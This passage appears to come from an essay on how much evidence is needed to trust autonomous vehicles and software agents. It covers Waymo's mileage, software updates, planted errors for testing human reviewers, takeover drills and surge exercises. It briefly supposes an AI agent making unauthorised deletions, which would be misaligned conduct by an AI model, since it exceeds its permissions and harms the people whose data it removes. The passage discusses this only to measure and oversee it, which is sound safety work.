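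Understanding Robots reports that Waymo drove more than 270 million driverless miles through July 2026 and considers this enough for rigorous comparisons with human drivers. It is enough for common kinds of crash. If people have a certain kind of crash once every million miles, they would have about 270 over that distance, so a large difference in Waymo's count would be obvious. The evidence on deaths is much thinner, and we have to assume that a fleet with fewer minor crashes also has fewer fatal ones.

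The calculation assumes that the system stays the same, but software changes. A fleet that drives 10 million miles a month and gets new software every month has only 10 million miles on any one version. Miles driven on older versions are still some evidence about the new one if the changes are small, but an update can introduce a fault that no earlier version had. Hsu and colleagues deal with this by giving every assurance about an agent an expiry date and a list of changes that cancel it early, such as a new model, new tools or the removal of an important safeguard.

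It also assumes that the miles already driven resemble future ones. If one mile in 10,000 is driven during a blackout, 300 million miles include only 30,000 in blackouts. With no failures in those, the company could claim a failure rate below one per 10,000 blackout miles, which is a poor guarantee. Even that overstates the evidence, because 1,000 cars in the same blackout face the same conditions and are closer to one test than to 1,000.

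Miles driven with a safety driver on board are even weaker evidence of how a car performs without one, because whenever the driver takes over, someone has to judge what the car would otherwise have done. Regulators would like to know how a system performs without people before they allow it to run that way, but the only way to find out is to run it without them.

Starting small makes this problem manageable. A fleet of 25 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, covers about 1.4 million miles a year. Even if the cars were ten times as deadly as human drivers, we would expect about one death every seven years. A fleet of 4,000 equally dangerous cars would kill about 22 people a year. A company can justify removing the safety driver from a few cars on much weaker evidence than it would need for thousands, if it expands only as the record improves. The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional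 remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis* describes such a start in December 2026, with driverless rides limited to downtown Las Vegas and certain other places.

Software agents can build up a record much faster. An agent would have to complete about 30,000 actions without an unauthorised deletion to show that it makes one in fewer than 10,000 actions on average, and a popular product could collect that many in minutes. But an unauthorised deletion, unlike a fatal crash, may go unnoticed for months, so someone would have to check all 30,000 actions before the record could count as evidence.

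### Testing the people

Companies that require a human operator rarely check that person's work with the kind of evidence they demand for the machine's. Under a proposal by Hsu and colleagues, a bank that says a person approves every important action would have to show from its logs that reviewers take time over approvals and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If the reviewers accept everything by reflex, the bank would have to describe the agent as one that runs by itself and calls a person only when it needs help.

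Logs are easy to misread or manipulate, though. A slow approval may mean the reviewer was away from the desk, and a manager could improve the figures by telling staff to wait 20 seconds and reject something now and then. Planted errors are a better test. The bank occasionally inserts a proposal that is clearly wrong, blocks it from taking effect, and records whether the reviewer catches it. Airports do something similar by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

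An employer needs many planted errors to measure a reviewer's catch rate well. A reviewer who catches 16 out of 20 has a measured rate of 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71–87%. At one planted error a week, 100 would take nearly two years, so the employer would have to pool results from a whole team. Planting errors more often would give a quicker answer, but it would make errors more common and reviewers more suspicious than usual.

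Some of the planted errors should resemble borderline cases, and the employer should mix in unusual but proper requests so that the test also measures wrong refusals.

Fallback operators need drills because their job is to take over. In these drills, Hsu and colleagues would measure whether the system requests help at the right moments, how long the person takes to acknowledge the request, and how long they take to gain competent control. They would also record what information reaches the person and what the system does in the meantime. It is important to measure acknowledgement and competent control separately because drivers in simulators took longer to steady the car than to press the takeover button.

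The 3/rate rule applies to people as well. To show with 95% confidence that operators respond too late in fewer than 1% of cases, a company needs about 300 drills without a late response. The drills would have to be unannounced and at all hours, because an operator's response to an expected drill at 10 a.m. doesn't show how quickly they would respond to an unexpected call at 4 a.m.

It takes a surge exercise to reveal the trouble Waymo had in San Francisco. Planted errors and individual drills would miss it, because the assistants may each have worked perfectly well. The company could send its staff as many simulated requests as a blackout might produce, with some staff absent and one of the phone systems down, while its real cars ran as usual. It would then measure the longest waits as well as the average ones, and have someone call the emergency hotline to time how long it takes to reach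 a person.

The company should also run the exercise with nobody answering, which would put the removal test into practice. A closed track with a few dozen cars would be enough to begin with. If the cars pull over and stay out of the way, the company can tolerate late answers from its staff. If the cars stop in the junction, it needs to fix that before it hires more people to answer.
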